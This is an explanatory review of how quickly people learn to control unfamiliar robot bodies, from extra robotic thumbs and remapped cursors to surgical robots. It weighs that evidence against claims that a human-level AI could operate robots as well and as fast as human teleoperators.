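# How Fast People Learn to Control Unfamiliar Robot Bodies, and What That Implies for Embodied AI

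## The argument from human operators, and how learning is measured

In teleoperation, a person operates a machine through controls and sensor feedback, without touching the work. Surgeons, bomb-disposal teams and pilots of underwater vehicles work this way. The operator has to manage a body with unfamiliar joints, a restricted view and often no sense of touch, and many people become good at it with practice.

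Because people become passable with an unfamiliar machine within hours and proficient within months, some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) infer that an AI of comparable general ability should do at least as well. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, "An AI system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot." AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that remote jobs as varied as mechanical engineering and animation already demand real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, and that a system with those skills has what it needs to run machinery. The conclusion matters because Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, and full automation requires AI that can do physical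 work.

### Three claims inside the argument

The hardware claim is that a robot's body permits at least what a person can do by operating it. A single demonstration can establish this for a single task. If an operator folds a shirt with a pair of grippers, those grippers can fold a shirt. Binder relies on this when citing remote manipulators, which have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later machines for underwater construction and surgery. Extending the claim beyond single tasks requires a record of what operators have done with particular machines, including how fast, with how much force and how reliably.

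In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether humanoid robots are of so little use because of their bodies or their brains. Cotra leans towards brains. Lee points to the human hand, with its many touch sensors and precise movements, and to the poor durability of robots. If a human operator succeeds at a task using the robot, its body cannot have been the obstacle to that task, but if the operator fails, the cause could be the body, the controls, the camera view or the operator's inexperience.

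The skill claim is that an AI with human-level general ability will control a robot at least as well as human operators do. A direct test would give both the same robot, task, cameras, delay and scoring. Nobody can run that test yet because current systems are, in Binder's own view, not close to AGI. The available evidence is indirect. It covers how good people become, what their skill depends on, and how well present AI systems do with comparable machines.

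The speed claim is that such an AI will learn a new robot at least as fast as human operators do. Testing it requires records of how both the humans and the AI improve from first contact with the robot, with practice measured in the same unit. Choosing that unit is difficult because an hour at the controls is not equivalent to an hour of recorded demonstrations. Prior experience also complicates the comparison, since an adult has spent decades using hands and tools, while an AI model starts with whatever its training contained. An AI could also satisfy the skill claim but fail the speed claim, for instance by matching an expert only after thousands of hours on that one machine.

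### The teleoperation loop

An operator looks at a screen or through a headset, decides what should happen next and moves a control. The machine moves, its cameras and other sensors send the result back, and the operator corrects. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) credits this description of the loop to Sheridan and Ferrell, who set it out in 1963.

A mapping is the rule that turns the operator's movements or commands into the machine's movements. In one common mapping, the gripper copies the position of the operator's hand, and in another, the tilt of a joystick sets the machine's speed. Mapping is harder when the two bodies differ in their degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways each can move) or in the lengths and limits of their joints. Engineers call the conversion of human motion into robot motion retargeting, and for robot hands it is never exact.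 *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites a systematic comparison of retargeting methods which concluded that mechanical differences prevent a full reproduction of human motion. Operators therefore have to learn, in part, how the machine's movements differ from those of their own hands.

Latency is the delay between a command and the moment the operator sees or feels its result. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* traces how it builds up through the operator's input, the network link, the filters and joint calculations, the physical response of the robot's limbs, and the video link back. Operators who cannot tell where the robot currently is overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up, and then reverse, which lengthens the task. On a humanoid robot controlled over Wi-Fi, *Teleopit* (2026) measured a delay of only about 0.05 to 0.15 seconds from the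 operator's movement to the first visible response, though this does not always cover the full round trip.

The return path can carry haptic feedback, meaning information returned through touch, as well as video. Force feedback is the kind that pushes back on the operator's hand. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), it allows more precise control of contact in jobs such as insertion and assembly. Many systems lack it, so their operators have to judge contact by eye.

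Software also helps control the robot. *Towards Universal Shared Control in Teleoperation Without Haptic Feedback* (2025) describes a system in which the operator indicates where the end of the robot's arm should go, while a controller works out the joint angles, keeps the arm within its limits and steadies a carried liquid. Both the operator and the controller deserve credit if the liquid stays in the glass. Such evidence supports the hardware claim as well as any other, but a fair test of the skill claim would give the AI and the person the same controller.

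### Learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against amount of practice. Performance can be measured by completion time, errors (collisions, dropped objects) or outcomes (whether a patient recovered without complications). Time is the most common measure, largely because it is easy to record and every trial yields a value.

Learners tend to improve quickly at first and then by less and less. The usual formula for this is an exponential:

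T(n) = T_end + (T_1 − T_end) e^(−n/k)

T_1 is the time on the first attempt, n is the number of practice trials since then, and T_end is the plateau, where further practice brings little measurable gain. The constant k is the number of trials it takes for the gap between current performance and the plateau to shrink to about 37% of its former size.

Suppose an operator needs 300 seconds on the first trial, with a plateau of 100 seconds and a k of 10. The gap to the plateau starts at 200 seconds. After 10 trials it is about 74 seconds, so the task takes about 174 seconds, and after 30 trials it is 10 seconds, so the task takes 110. Each trial closes about 9.5% of the remaining gap.

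*Learning curve for robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty* fitted an exponential curve to 200 knee replacements, which were robot-assisted but not teleoperated. The curve levelled off at about 89 minutes, with a rate of 0.035 per case, equivalent to a k of about 29. At that rate, half of the improvement remained after 20 cases.

The main alternative is the power law, T(N) = T_end + B·N^(−r), in which N is the trial number counted from one, B is the gap between the first trial's time and the plateau T_end, and r is the learning rate. Each trial removes roughly r/N of the remaining gap, a share that shrinks as trials accumulate. The table compares the operator above with a power-law learner who has the same first-trial time, plateau and time after 10 trials (r is about 0.42).

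| Practice trials since the first | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 s | 300 s |
| 10 | 174 s | 174 s |
| 20 | 127 s | 156 s |
| 30 | 110 s | 148 s |
| 100 | 100 s | 129 s |

The exponential learner comes within 10 seconds of the plateau after 30 trials, while the power-law learner needs about 1,300. The two would be hard to tell apart after only 10 noisy trials, which is a reason to distrust long extrapolations from short studies.

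For decades psychologists favoured the power law. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) recount in *Refining the Law of Practice* that it fitted better than the exponential in all 15 experiments of an influential 1981 analysis, which had averaged the data across participants. When later researchers fitted each person separately, the exponential did better in most cases. Averaging had created much of the discrepancy, because everyone contributes to the early gains in a group average but only the slow learners contribute to the late ones, which gives the average a long tail that individuals lack. Evans and colleagues also tested a delayed exponential, which multiplies the starting gap by (τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rn)). When τ is zero this is the ordinary exponential, and larger values add a slow start. The delayed exponential fitted best in a clear majority of the tasks. Those tasks measured response times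 in laboratories, so applying the result to robots is a guess, though a plausible one for operators who spend their first few trials working out which way the arm will go.

The shape of the learning curve may also depend more on the job than on the learner. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, defines the level of learning as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered. If there are ten equally common situations, the curve is close to an exponential with a k of 10. If a few situations are common and a great many are rare, it is a power law. By this model, an operator repeating one bench exercise should level off early, while an operator in the field, who meets many kinds of rare problems, should keep learning for a long time. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out transfer between situations, which is a serious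 omission for people who come to a robot with a lifetime of manual skill. The analysis also shows that quite different mechanisms can produce identical curves, so a human and an AI with matching curves need not be learning in the same way.

### Cumulative sums and "cases to plateau"

Surgical researchers often use another tool, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. They take the time of each operation, subtract the average time for the whole series and keep a running total:

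S_i = (Y_1 − Ȳ) + (Y_2 − Ȳ) + … + (Y_i − Ȳ)

Y_i is the duration of the i-th operation and Ȳ is the average duration. The total climbs during the early operations, which are slower than average, and falls as later ones become faster than average. Many studies treat the peak as the point at which the surgeon has overcome the learning curve, and some draw further conclusions from the plot. *Robotic‐assisted laparoscopic ureteral reimplantation using the LUAA technique*, for example, uses the plot's shape to divide it into phases of learning, competency, proficiency and mastery.

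The peak only marks where the surgeon's times cross the surgeon's average, which depends on how long the researchers kept counting. In the worked example, the operator averages 142 seconds over 50 trials, and the peak falls at the 16th trial. Over 100 trials, the average drops to 121 seconds and the peak moves to the 23rd, although the operator learns at the same pace. At the 16th trial, the operator is supposedly proficient but still 45% slower than at the plateau.

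Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CUSUM learning curves*, found the same shift in the logs of 1,486 surgeons repairing hernias with the da Vinci surgical robot. When the analysis covered 50 operations, the peak fell between the 14th and 20th case, depending on how quickly the surgeons had accumulated their first cases. When it covered 100, the peak fell between the 29th and 39th. The team works for Intuitive Surgical, which makes the robot, and the finding casts doubt on its own customers' training statistics. Rakovich, Woodall and Steiner (2022), in *Comment on the CUSUM surgical learning curve analysis in Dimitrovska et al*, add the simpler objection that lengthening every operation by 30 minutes does not change the plot at all. A surgeon who is half an hour slower than a colleague in every case can therefore have the same curve and the same number of "cases to proficiency". Rakovich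 and colleagues recommend fitting a model to the raw times.

A plateau is specific to one learner, one method and one machine, so better statistics would not turn "cases to plateau" into "cases to excellence". Two operators with the same k approach their plateaus at the same pace even if one settles at 100 seconds and the other at 60. Some plateaus are temporary. Novikov cites Bryan and Harter's 1899 study of telegraphists, whose scores stalled while they moved from hearing letters to hearing words, then rose again. The hardware sets other plateaus. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a robot. Over four trials, teleoperated completion time fell by 27 seconds per trial and had not levelled off, but the measures governed by the robot's speed limit and joint range showed no detectable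 change.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as having learned the task. *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery* notes that some studies use the plateau of the learning curve, others use its first bend, and some judge by eye.

### Time and errors

A single curve can hide parts of a task that improve at different rates. In *A Rapid Instrument Exchange System for Humanoid Robots in Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026), novices used a humanoid robot to exchange surgical instruments. Their times for attaching and detaching the instruments dropped fast and converged over 20 trials, but their times for moving the whole robot into position did not clearly converge.

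Speed can also improve without safety improving. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2019), 20 people drove a simulated search-and-rescue robot through the same course five times in a session of about 75 minutes. They got faster but were still slower than an expert at the end, and their number of collisions did not change. The unchanged collision count is hard to interpret because there were few collisions to begin with, all of them happened under manual control, and participants mostly let the robot drive itself.

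The problem is more serious with surgical complications. *Systematic review of learning curves in robot‐assisted surgery* includes eight studies that reported whether surgeons had got past the learning curve for complications. In five of them, at least one surgeon had not done so by the end of the study. This lag does not always occur. In *Robotic versus open pancreatoduodenectomy after completion of the learning curve*, a study of pancreas operations, the CUSUM turning points were case 51 for time and case 55 for major complications, though the usual doubts about what such points mean apply here too.

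One reason to expect a lag is that every operation provides a time to measure, but most have no complications, so a change in the complication rate takes more operations to detect. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% with conventional statistical confidence requires more than 400 operations before the change and as many after it, while a drop in operating time can show up within a few dozen. Novikov's model suggests a second reason. The average time depends mostly on common situations, which operators master early. If serious errors come mostly from rare situations, an operator can reach full speed long before encountering them.

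## Learning to use an extra thumb or a remapped body

In the laboratory, researchers can choose how unfamiliar a body to give someone and can record the first minute of use, which field studies of operators rarely capture. The best-documented case is the Third Thumb, a 3D-printed robotic thumb designed by Dani Clode. It straps to the little-finger side of the right hand, opposite the wearer's own thumb. The wearer controls its two degrees of freedom with pressure sensors under the big toes. Pressing with the right toe pulls the robotic thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers. Pressing harder moves it further, and it returns when the wearer lets go.

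### The first minute and the first week

In *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024) tested 596 visitors to a London science exhibition, aged 3 to 96. Four children could not use the robotic thumb. It did not fit a three-year-old, and three others, aged five, six and seven, were too light to work the sensors. Everyone else had up to a minute to try it while an experimenter explained the task, and then 60 seconds to move objects into a basket. Visitors picked up pegs with only the robotic thumb on the first three days, and foam objects with the thumb and their own fingers or palm together on the last two.

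Of the 592 people who tried a task, 579 (97.8%) succeeded. They took a median of 3.5 seconds per peg and 5.3 seconds per foam object. Of the 13 who failed, three could not complete the task and ten moved the objects without using the thumb, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions. Six of the 13 were under ten years old.

Children aged 11 and under did worse than those aged 12 to 16, who did worse than adults aged 17 to 33. On average, adults over 33 did about as well as younger adults, but performance within the older group declined with age. Men and women did equally well, as did left-handers and right-handers. People with manual hobbies or musical training had no clear advantage, though the evidence for this was weaker.

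Success in this trial meant using the thumb to move objects the team had chosen for beginners. The trial did not establish how well the same people would have done after training, and Clode and colleagues expect that practice might reveal differences between users that don't show in a single minute.

*Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (Kieliba, Clode and colleagues, 2021) followed 20 people through five days of training with the same device. The participants had the thumb switched on for about three hours a day and moved it for 1.4 of those hours, or about seven hours over the five days. They built towers of wooden blocks with the thumb and one finger, used the thumb to help hold a cup while stirring it, and stacked rolls of tape with the thumb while the rest of the hand was full.

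Participants improved at every task. They also became better at touching the extra thumb to their own fingertips while blindfolded, so they had gained some sense of its position. Doing mental arithmetic at the same time did not measurably impair their tower building, even on the first day.

Another 11 people wore an extra thumb that did not move and did the same tasks with their own five fingers. They outperformed the people with working extra thumbs on every task except those in which the extra thumb held an object to free the other fingers. Kieliba and colleagues conclude that people would need long practice before the extra thumb brought a practical benefit. The comparison is demanding because the control group had used their fingers all their lives, but it is also the comparison a buyer of such a device would make.

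The training may also have had a drawback. Brain scans taken without the thumb showed that the activity patterns for the fingers of the right hand had become less distinct from one another. But this change did not differ significantly from that in the control group. It also seemed to have partly faded in the 12 people scanned again about a week later.

Studies should therefore measure first use and mastery separately. First use is getting any result with the machine, and mastery is doing the job about as well as the machine allows, or at least as well as with the method it replaces. Nearly everyone achieved first use of the Third Thumb within two minutes, but five days of training did not bring mastery of most tasks.

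### Virtual arms and tails

Virtual reality can give people stranger bodies than engineers can build. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of the field, coined the term "homuncular flexibility" for people's ability to control a body unlike their own when software remaps their movements onto it. The name refers to the homunculus, the brain's map of the body.

In a 2015 study by Won, Bailenson, Lanier and colleagues, participants began to move their own legs more when software made an avatar's legs more useful than its arms. In a second experiment, people with a third virtual arm learned to hit more targets than people with two. In 2013, Steptoe, Steed and Slater gave 32 people an avatar with a tail, which followed the hips of half the participants and moved at random for the rest. Those who could control the tail performed better and felt more strongly that it belonged to them.

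A review, *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* (2022), also concludes that people can feel ownership and control of extra virtual limbs. It cites research in which people preferred three hands to two for demanding tasks.

These experiments are good evidence that people can quickly start using unfamiliar limbs. They provide much less evidence about mastery, because the sessions were short and the tail experiment compared a controllable tail with an uncontrollable one. Virtual limbs also have no weight and cannot drop or break anything, unlike the real robots people now control through similar headsets.

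### Two speeds of adaptation

Part of the reason early gains come so quickly is that people learn from error at more than one speed. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, asked 14 people to reach for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm. The robot pushed their hands sideways, harder the faster they moved, and they learned to push back. The researchers explained the results with two processes that learn side by side. After each trial, each process retains part of what it has learned and corrects part of the latest error:

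x_f(n+1) = A_f x_f(n) + B_f e(n)

x_s(n+1) = A_s x_s(n) + B_s e(n)

x(n) = x_f(n) + x_s(n)

e(n) = f(n) − x(n)

Here f(n) is the disturbance on trial n, x(n) is the person's total compensation for it, and e(n) is the remaining error. The subscripts mark the fast and slow processes. A is the share of earlier learning that a process retains, and B is the share of the error that it corrects. With the best-fitting values, the fast process retained 59% of its learning from one trial to the next and corrected 21% of the error, while the slow process retained 99.2% but corrected only 2%.

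Suppose the disturbance is 1 and the person starts with no compensation. The first error is 1, so the fast process learns 0.21 and the slow process learns 0.02, which leaves an error of 0.77 on the second trial. The fast process then keeps 0.59 × 0.21 = 0.124 and adds 0.21 × 0.77 = 0.162, which makes 0.286. The slow process keeps 0.020 and adds 0.015, which makes 0.035. Total compensation after two trials is about 0.32. The table continues the calculation for later trials.

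| Point in training | Fast process | Slow process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 trial | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| After 3 trials | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| After 10 trials | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| After 30 trials | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| After 100 trials | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| After 3 further trials with the disturbance reversed | −0.47 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| After 8 further trials with the error held at zero | −0.01 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

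With these values the plateau is 0.75. The learner gets almost halfway there in three trials, then takes about a hundred more to come close. The curve is the sum of two exponentials, with k values of about 1 and 47 trials. An experimenter who stopped after ten trials could easily mistake the slow part for a plateau.

The last two rows show what the model predicts after three trials with the disturbance reversed. The slow process still holds most of the original learning, but the fast process cancels it out, so the person seems to have forgotten everything. If the errors then stop, the fast process fades within a few trials and the old compensation comes back.

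Smith and colleagues tested this by measuring how hard people pushed sideways while the robot held their hand to a straight path, which left almost no sideways error to learn from. The original pattern of force re-emerged over the first 10 to 20 trials and then gradually declined. A model with only one process cannot produce this rebound.

The same arithmetic explains why people relearn faster than they learn, which psychologists call savings. If the original disturbance returns just after the three reversed trials, the model's compensation reaches 0.41 after one trial, compared with 0.23 the first time. An operator who seems to have forgotten how to control a machine may therefore recover the skill quickly.

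The model covers minutes of practice in a single session, and Smith and colleagues expect slower processes to matter over longer periods. Forano and Franklin (2020) point out another limitation in *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation*. In the model, learning a new task erases the previous one, whereas people with suitable cues can learn opposite disturbances at the same time. An operator who alternates between two machines needs that ability.

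Learning at two speeds does not require two separate systems in the brain. The simulated neural network in *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* (2025) often learned at two speeds similar to those in people, but sometimes at only one, depending on its random initial connections.

### Adapting an old skill and building a new one

People learn to push back against a sideways force through adaptation, which means adjusting a skill they already have. Other mappings require de novo learning, in which the nervous system forms a new controller, a rule for turning what a person sees into movement.

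Gradual error correction makes performance worse when software flips left and right. If the cursor lands to the left of its target, a person would normally move their hand further right, but this sends the cursor further left. They have to learn a different response.

*De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* (Yang, Cowan and Haith, 2021) compared the two kinds of learning in a single session. Software rotated the cursor's movement by 90 degrees for ten people and mirrored it about a diagonal for another ten. Each person made 450 practice reaches to stationary targets. Between blocks of reaches, they tracked a target that moved unpredictably, combining slow swings with fast ones of up to about two cycles per second.

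By the end, the rotation group had corrected for about 73 of the 90 degrees while tracking. When the researchers removed the rotation and told the group they had done so, participants' movements were still off by about 32 degrees. This aftereffect is the usual sign of adaptation. The mirror group had no clear aftereffect. They learned to follow the target's slower movements, up to about one cycle per second, but their hands still responded to faster ones much as they had before training.

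Yang and colleagues think it unlikely that the mirror group was instead working out each movement deliberately, by aiming at an imaginary target. Earlier experiments suggested that such re-aiming adds about 300 milliseconds to each movement, but the mirror group's delay had grown by an average of only 191 milliseconds. Most participants also said they did worse when they thought about how to move. The rotation group probably built part of a new controller too, since the aftereffect accounts for less than half of its improvement.

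A new controller does not always take longer to learn. In *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning*, Gastrock, 't Hart and Henriques (2024) trained the same people on a mirrored cursor and a 30-degree rotation, and found no evidence that they learned the two at different rates or levelled off at different points. The most likely reason this differs from the tracking results is that people have time to think when they reach for a stationary target, but not when they follow a fast-moving one. An operator could therefore seem proficient with a remapped control in a job that allows pauses, but fail when something moves quickly.

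In a 2022 study by Haith and colleagues, people controlled one cursor with both hands through an unfamiliar mapping. They struggled at first, even though they knew the rule. After four days they performed almost as well as they did with an ordinary cursor, but a small gap persisted.

*Task-relevant haptic feedback improves asymptotic performance in de novo arm control acquisition* (Howard and Alvarez-Hidalgo, 2026) used a task closer to robot operation. Sixteen people steered a simulated arm on a screen by sliding two handles backwards and forwards. The left handle set the shoulder angle and the right handle set the elbow angle, so moving the arm's tip in a straight line required moving both hands at once by different amounts. Participants made 2,380 movements on each of two days.

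At first participants moved one hand, stopped, and then moved the other. By the end of the first day they were moving both together, along straighter paths and in less time. For most of the second day, sideways forces disturbed the arm. Participants adapted the skill they had learned only the day before to counter these forces, and showed aftereffects when the forces stopped.

Half of the participants also felt a simulated two-kilogram weight at the tip of the arm. This group ended with smaller errors under the sideways forces than the other half, but there was no good evidence that they learned faster. The weight was still present during that test and may have steadied the arm, so the smaller errors may not have come from better learning.

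In these experiments, people did most of their adapting to a simple disturbance within about a hundred trials, or less than an hour. They can learn to use a new controller passably within a few hundred trials, but may need several days and thousands of movements to use it fluently. These ranges are rough because the experiments used different tasks and standards of success.

People draw on old abilities even when they learn a new way to control something. In *De novo sensorimotor learning through reuse of movement components*, Gabriel, Mushtaq and Morehead (2024) had people control a device with electrical signals from their muscles, using a combination of movements they had not practised. They learned mainly by selecting and retiming muscle outputs they could already produce. An adult beginner therefore already has a stock of movements to recombine.

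### Extra limbs with less to learn

The wearer controls the Third Thumb with their toes, so it cannot be used while walking. *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface* (2026) calls this augmentation by transfer, because the wearer gains movement in one part of the body by giving it up in another. Augmentation by extension instead uses control signals that do not interfere with normal movement. The paper presents such a system, which uses brain signals to control robotic limbs while the natural limbs stay free.

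*Tri-manual interaction in hybrid BCI-VR systems* (2025) pursues the same goal with cheaper equipment. It combines eye tracking with a single-channel headset that records brain activity, so that a virtual limb can fetch a third object while the user's hands handle two others. Brain signals still provide cruder control than a toe. The paper cites an experiment in which software detected with 78% accuracy whether people were imagining moving an extra thumb. That provides a single yes-or-no signal, while the Third Thumb's sensors provide two continuous ones.

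Another approach is to let the limb control itself. *EgoThumb* (Su, 2026) describes a robotic thumb with a camera facing the palm. A policy (a trained program that turns sensor readings into robot movements) infers the wearer's intent from the positions of the hand and the object, and moves the thumb without an explicit command. Su reports that it works across a range of users and settings. The wearer still has to learn to work alongside the thumb, but doesn't have to learn which toe moves it which way, so quick success with such a device is weaker evidence of human learning than quick success with the Third Thumb.

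## Surgeons at the robotic console

Surgery provides some of the most detailed evidence on how people learn teleoperation, because hospitals time their operations and often follow patients for years. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon usually sits at a console in the operating room and controls instruments that enter the patient through small incisions. In conventional keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, the surgeon holds long, thin instruments that pass through similar incisions. Researchers can therefore compare the two methods in people who are new to both.

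### The da Vinci console

The da Vinci has a control for each hand. Chao (2021), in *Intro to daVinci Robotic Surgery Simulation*, tells trainees to put the thumb and middle finger through the loops on each control, leaving the index finger free to press a button. When the surgeon turns a wrist or closes the fingers, the tip of the instrument inside the patient does the same. Gall, Alrawashdeh and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortening surgical training through robotics* that the instruments have wrists and seven degrees of freedom.

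A computer adjusts the surgeon's hand movements before the instruments reproduce them. According to *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues*, it filters out hand tremor faster than six cycles per second and can shrink movements by up to five to one, so five centimetres at the hand become one at the instrument tip. Two camera channels, one for each eye, give the surgeon a view with depth. According to *Problem Solver*, an account by the manufacturer, Intuitive, the delay between light reaching the camera and the picture reaching the surgeon is under 16 milliseconds. That is far too short for a surgeon to notice, but it doesn't include the delay between the hand moving and the instrument moving.

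Without a clutch, the surgeon's hands would soon run out of room. Pressing it disconnects the hands from the instruments, so the surgeon can move their hands back to a comfortable position, much as people lift a computer mouse when they reach the edge of the desk. The index-finger button disconnects one hand and a pedal disconnects both. Other pedals move the camera, switch between two instruments on the same side, and apply electric current to cut or seal tissue. The hand controls work only while the surgeon's head is in the viewer.

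This mapping is easier to learn than the one for ordinary keyhole instruments, which pivot at the incision, so the tip moves left when the surgeon's hand moves right. The long shaft also amplifies tremor, and the tip usually has no wrist. The da Vinci's software removes the reversal, and according to *Medical telerobotic systems*, its stereoscopic display restores hand–eye coordination. Keyhole surgery therefore resembles the mirrored cursor in Yang and colleagues' experiment, for which people had to build a new controller, while the da Vinci lets surgeons reuse much of the controller they already have.

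Surgeons still have to get used to the clutch, the camera, the extra arm and, on most models, judging force by eye. Chao says beginners often hit the sides of the console or end up with their hands pressed close to their bodies, and urges them to use the clutch more.

Precise control of the wrist also takes time. In preliminary results from *Fine Wrist Control as a Marker of Surgical Teleoperation Expertise* (2026), novices and experts bent their wrists by similar amounts in simple straight-across movements. In harder trials that required turning the instrument over, novices bent their wrists 47 degrees and experts 33. Both groups rotated their forearms by similar amounts.

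### Beginners on simulators and practice tasks

Beginners can usually make some use of the robot on their first attempts, but they are slow. *Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks* (Deravi, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 medical students with five surgeons who had each done more than 250 robotic operations. The students took an average of 33 minutes to complete six simulated tasks, and the surgeons took 12. In a task that involved moving rings and using the clutch and camera, the students' median score was 1 out of 100 and the surgeons' was 94.

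Three students nevertheless matched the surgeons' benchmarks for both time and score on their first attempt at a task. The simulator also made some tasks artificially hard. Virtual thread does not behave like real thread, and the surgeons scored zero on four of their ten recorded knot-tying attempts because they tore a virtual tower from its base. A simulator score therefore partly reflects how well someone has learned to use the simulator.

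Beginners improve quickly with practice. Thomaschewski, Kist and colleagues (2024) followed seven German surgeons, all in the last years of residency or recently out of it, through the training programme described in *Conception and prospective multicentric validation of a Robotic Surgery Training Curriculum (RoSTraC)*. The surgeons met all of the da Vinci simulator's targets after an average of eight hours, with a median of three repetitions per exercise. They then practised on the robot itself, repeating one suturing exercise at least 20 times and three simulated operations five times each. Expert ratings of their work on artificial organs rose from 17.1 to 23.1, though the study had no comparison group and had video for only five of the seven surgeons.

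It is less clear how much simulator practice people need. *Effectiveness and feasibility of short-course simulator training for robotic surgery novices* randomly assigned 52 novices to either 10 or 20 simulator runs. The average final efficiency scores were 48 and 52, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. But scores varied so much between people that the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit from the extra runs.

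Gall and colleagues randomly assigned 20 junior surgical trainees and 20 medical students to either the robot or keyhole instruments. The trainees had six hours of practice and the students had two. Everyone then operated on human cadavers. In 40 minutes, the students using the robot completed a median of 8.7 stitches with 15.5 errors, while those using keyhole instruments completed 3.5 with 40 errors.

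The students were also almost as fast as the trainees when both used the robot, taking 4.6 minutes per stitch compared with 4.5. With keyhole instruments, the students took 11.7 minutes and the trainees 7.3. The trainees had more practice and about two years of surgical training, so their advantage on the robot was surprisingly small. The trial had only ten people per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference in quality. The assessors could also see from the videos which method each person had used.

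Five trainees using keyhole instruments took an average of 18 minutes to separate the gallbladder from the liver, while five using the robot took 31. Assessors nevertheless rated the robotic work more highly.

The robot's benefit was smaller in a harder test. In *Robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic bowel anastomoses*, Haney, Kowalewski and colleagues (2023) asked 40 surgeons who had never operated with a robot to join sections of bowel in live pigs, both with a robot and by keyhole surgery, in random order. Overall, neither quality nor time differed significantly between the two methods. The 24 surgeons with little keyhole experience had average quality scores of 52 with the robot and 48 without it, a barely statistically significant difference, and they were no faster with it.

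Participants who had done more than 100 keyhole operations outperformed the novices when using keyhole instruments, but not significantly when using the robot. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of that gap, so it is weak evidence that keyhole experience gives no advantage at the console.

Leijte, de Blaauw and colleagues recorded learning knot by knot in *Robot assisted versus laparoscopic suturing learning curve in a simulated setting* (2019). The table shows the median time per knot.

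| Knot | Keyhole | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 611 s | 251 s |
| 6th | 324 s | 165 s |
| 11th | 257 s | 149 s |
| 18th | 186 s | 112 s |

The robot group was much faster from the first knot, but the two groups moved between phases of learning at almost the same points, at the fifth and ninth knots for the keyhole group and the fourth and ninth for the robot group. Counting the knots needed to reach proficiency would therefore have left out nearly all of the robot's advantage.

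The robot group also tied fewer adequate knots, with 73% passing by the eleventh attempt, compared with 100% in the keyhole group. This may have been another fault of the virtual thread, since a more lenient standard brought the robot group to 100% by the seventh knot. The groups are also hard to compare because they used different simulators, and because 17 of the 30 people in the robot group had keyhole experience, while nobody in the keyhole group did.

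The robot's advantage is less consistent in studies of whole operations. *Comparison between learning curves of robot-assisted and laparoscopic surgery in gynaecology* (2024) found only six studies that measured learning curves well enough to include. In three of them, surgeons needed fewer operations to learn robotic surgery than keyhole surgery.

### Operating time

Learning to operate on patients usually takes surgeons dozens of cases, whereas learning the exercises takes hours. Qu and Harling (2025), in *Exploring and analysing learning curves in robotic-assisted thoracoscopic anatomical lung resections*, reviewed 29 studies of 106 surgeons removing parts of the lung. Surgeons reached what Qu and Harling call competency at about 20 cases and proficiency at about 60. Operations became about 34 minutes shorter between the first phase of learning and the second, and another 17.5 minutes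 shorter between the second and the third, so roughly a third of the reduction came after surgeons had reached competency.

The gap between the first and last phases was 42 minutes on the newer da Vinci Xi and 57 on older models. That could mean beginners find the newer robot easier, but the margins of error overlap.

Counts for other operations fall in a similar range. *Learning curve of robotic colectomy* (2025), a review of 35 studies of operations to remove part of the colon, gives an average of 45 cases, with a range of 20 to 70. *Learning curve for Da Vinci single–port robotic rectal cancer surgery* (2025) covered 73 patients at one hospital, using a version of the robot that passes all its instruments through a single incision. The turning point came at case 46, and average operating time fell from 188 minutes before it to 155 after. But the series mixed three procedures with average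 times ranging from 145 to 213 minutes, so a change in the mix could have produced some of that fall.

Estimates of how many cases surgeons need to learn an operation vary most for prostate removal. Tokas, Mavridis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery*, reviewed 82 studies of cancer operations on the prostate, kidney and bladder. For prostate surgery, operating time levelled off after anywhere from 100 to 400 cases. In one study that counted each step separately, surgeons needed 13 cases to learn docking (connecting the robot's arms to the ports in the patient) and 52 to learn to join the bladder to the urethra. Yet the study put the whole operation at 25 cases, fewer than several of its steps, so that count cannot mean that the surgeon has mastered the operation.

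### Why the counts vary

Many surgeons in these studies already knew the operation. *Robotic gastrectomy for gastric cancer* notes that experienced stomach surgeons needed 11 to 25 cases to learn the robotic version, compared with 40 to 60 for the keyhole version. This difference may overstate the robot's advantage, because most of the robotic group had already done much of their learning with earlier patients. The review found no study of robotic surgeons without keyhole experience.

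The choice of patients can make a learning curve look shorter or longer than it is. If a surgeon starts with easy cases, early operating times are low and the curve seems short. Harder cases later may raise times again and hide continued improvement. Tokas and colleagues rated none of the studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias, and few of those studies adjusted for differences between patients or tumours.

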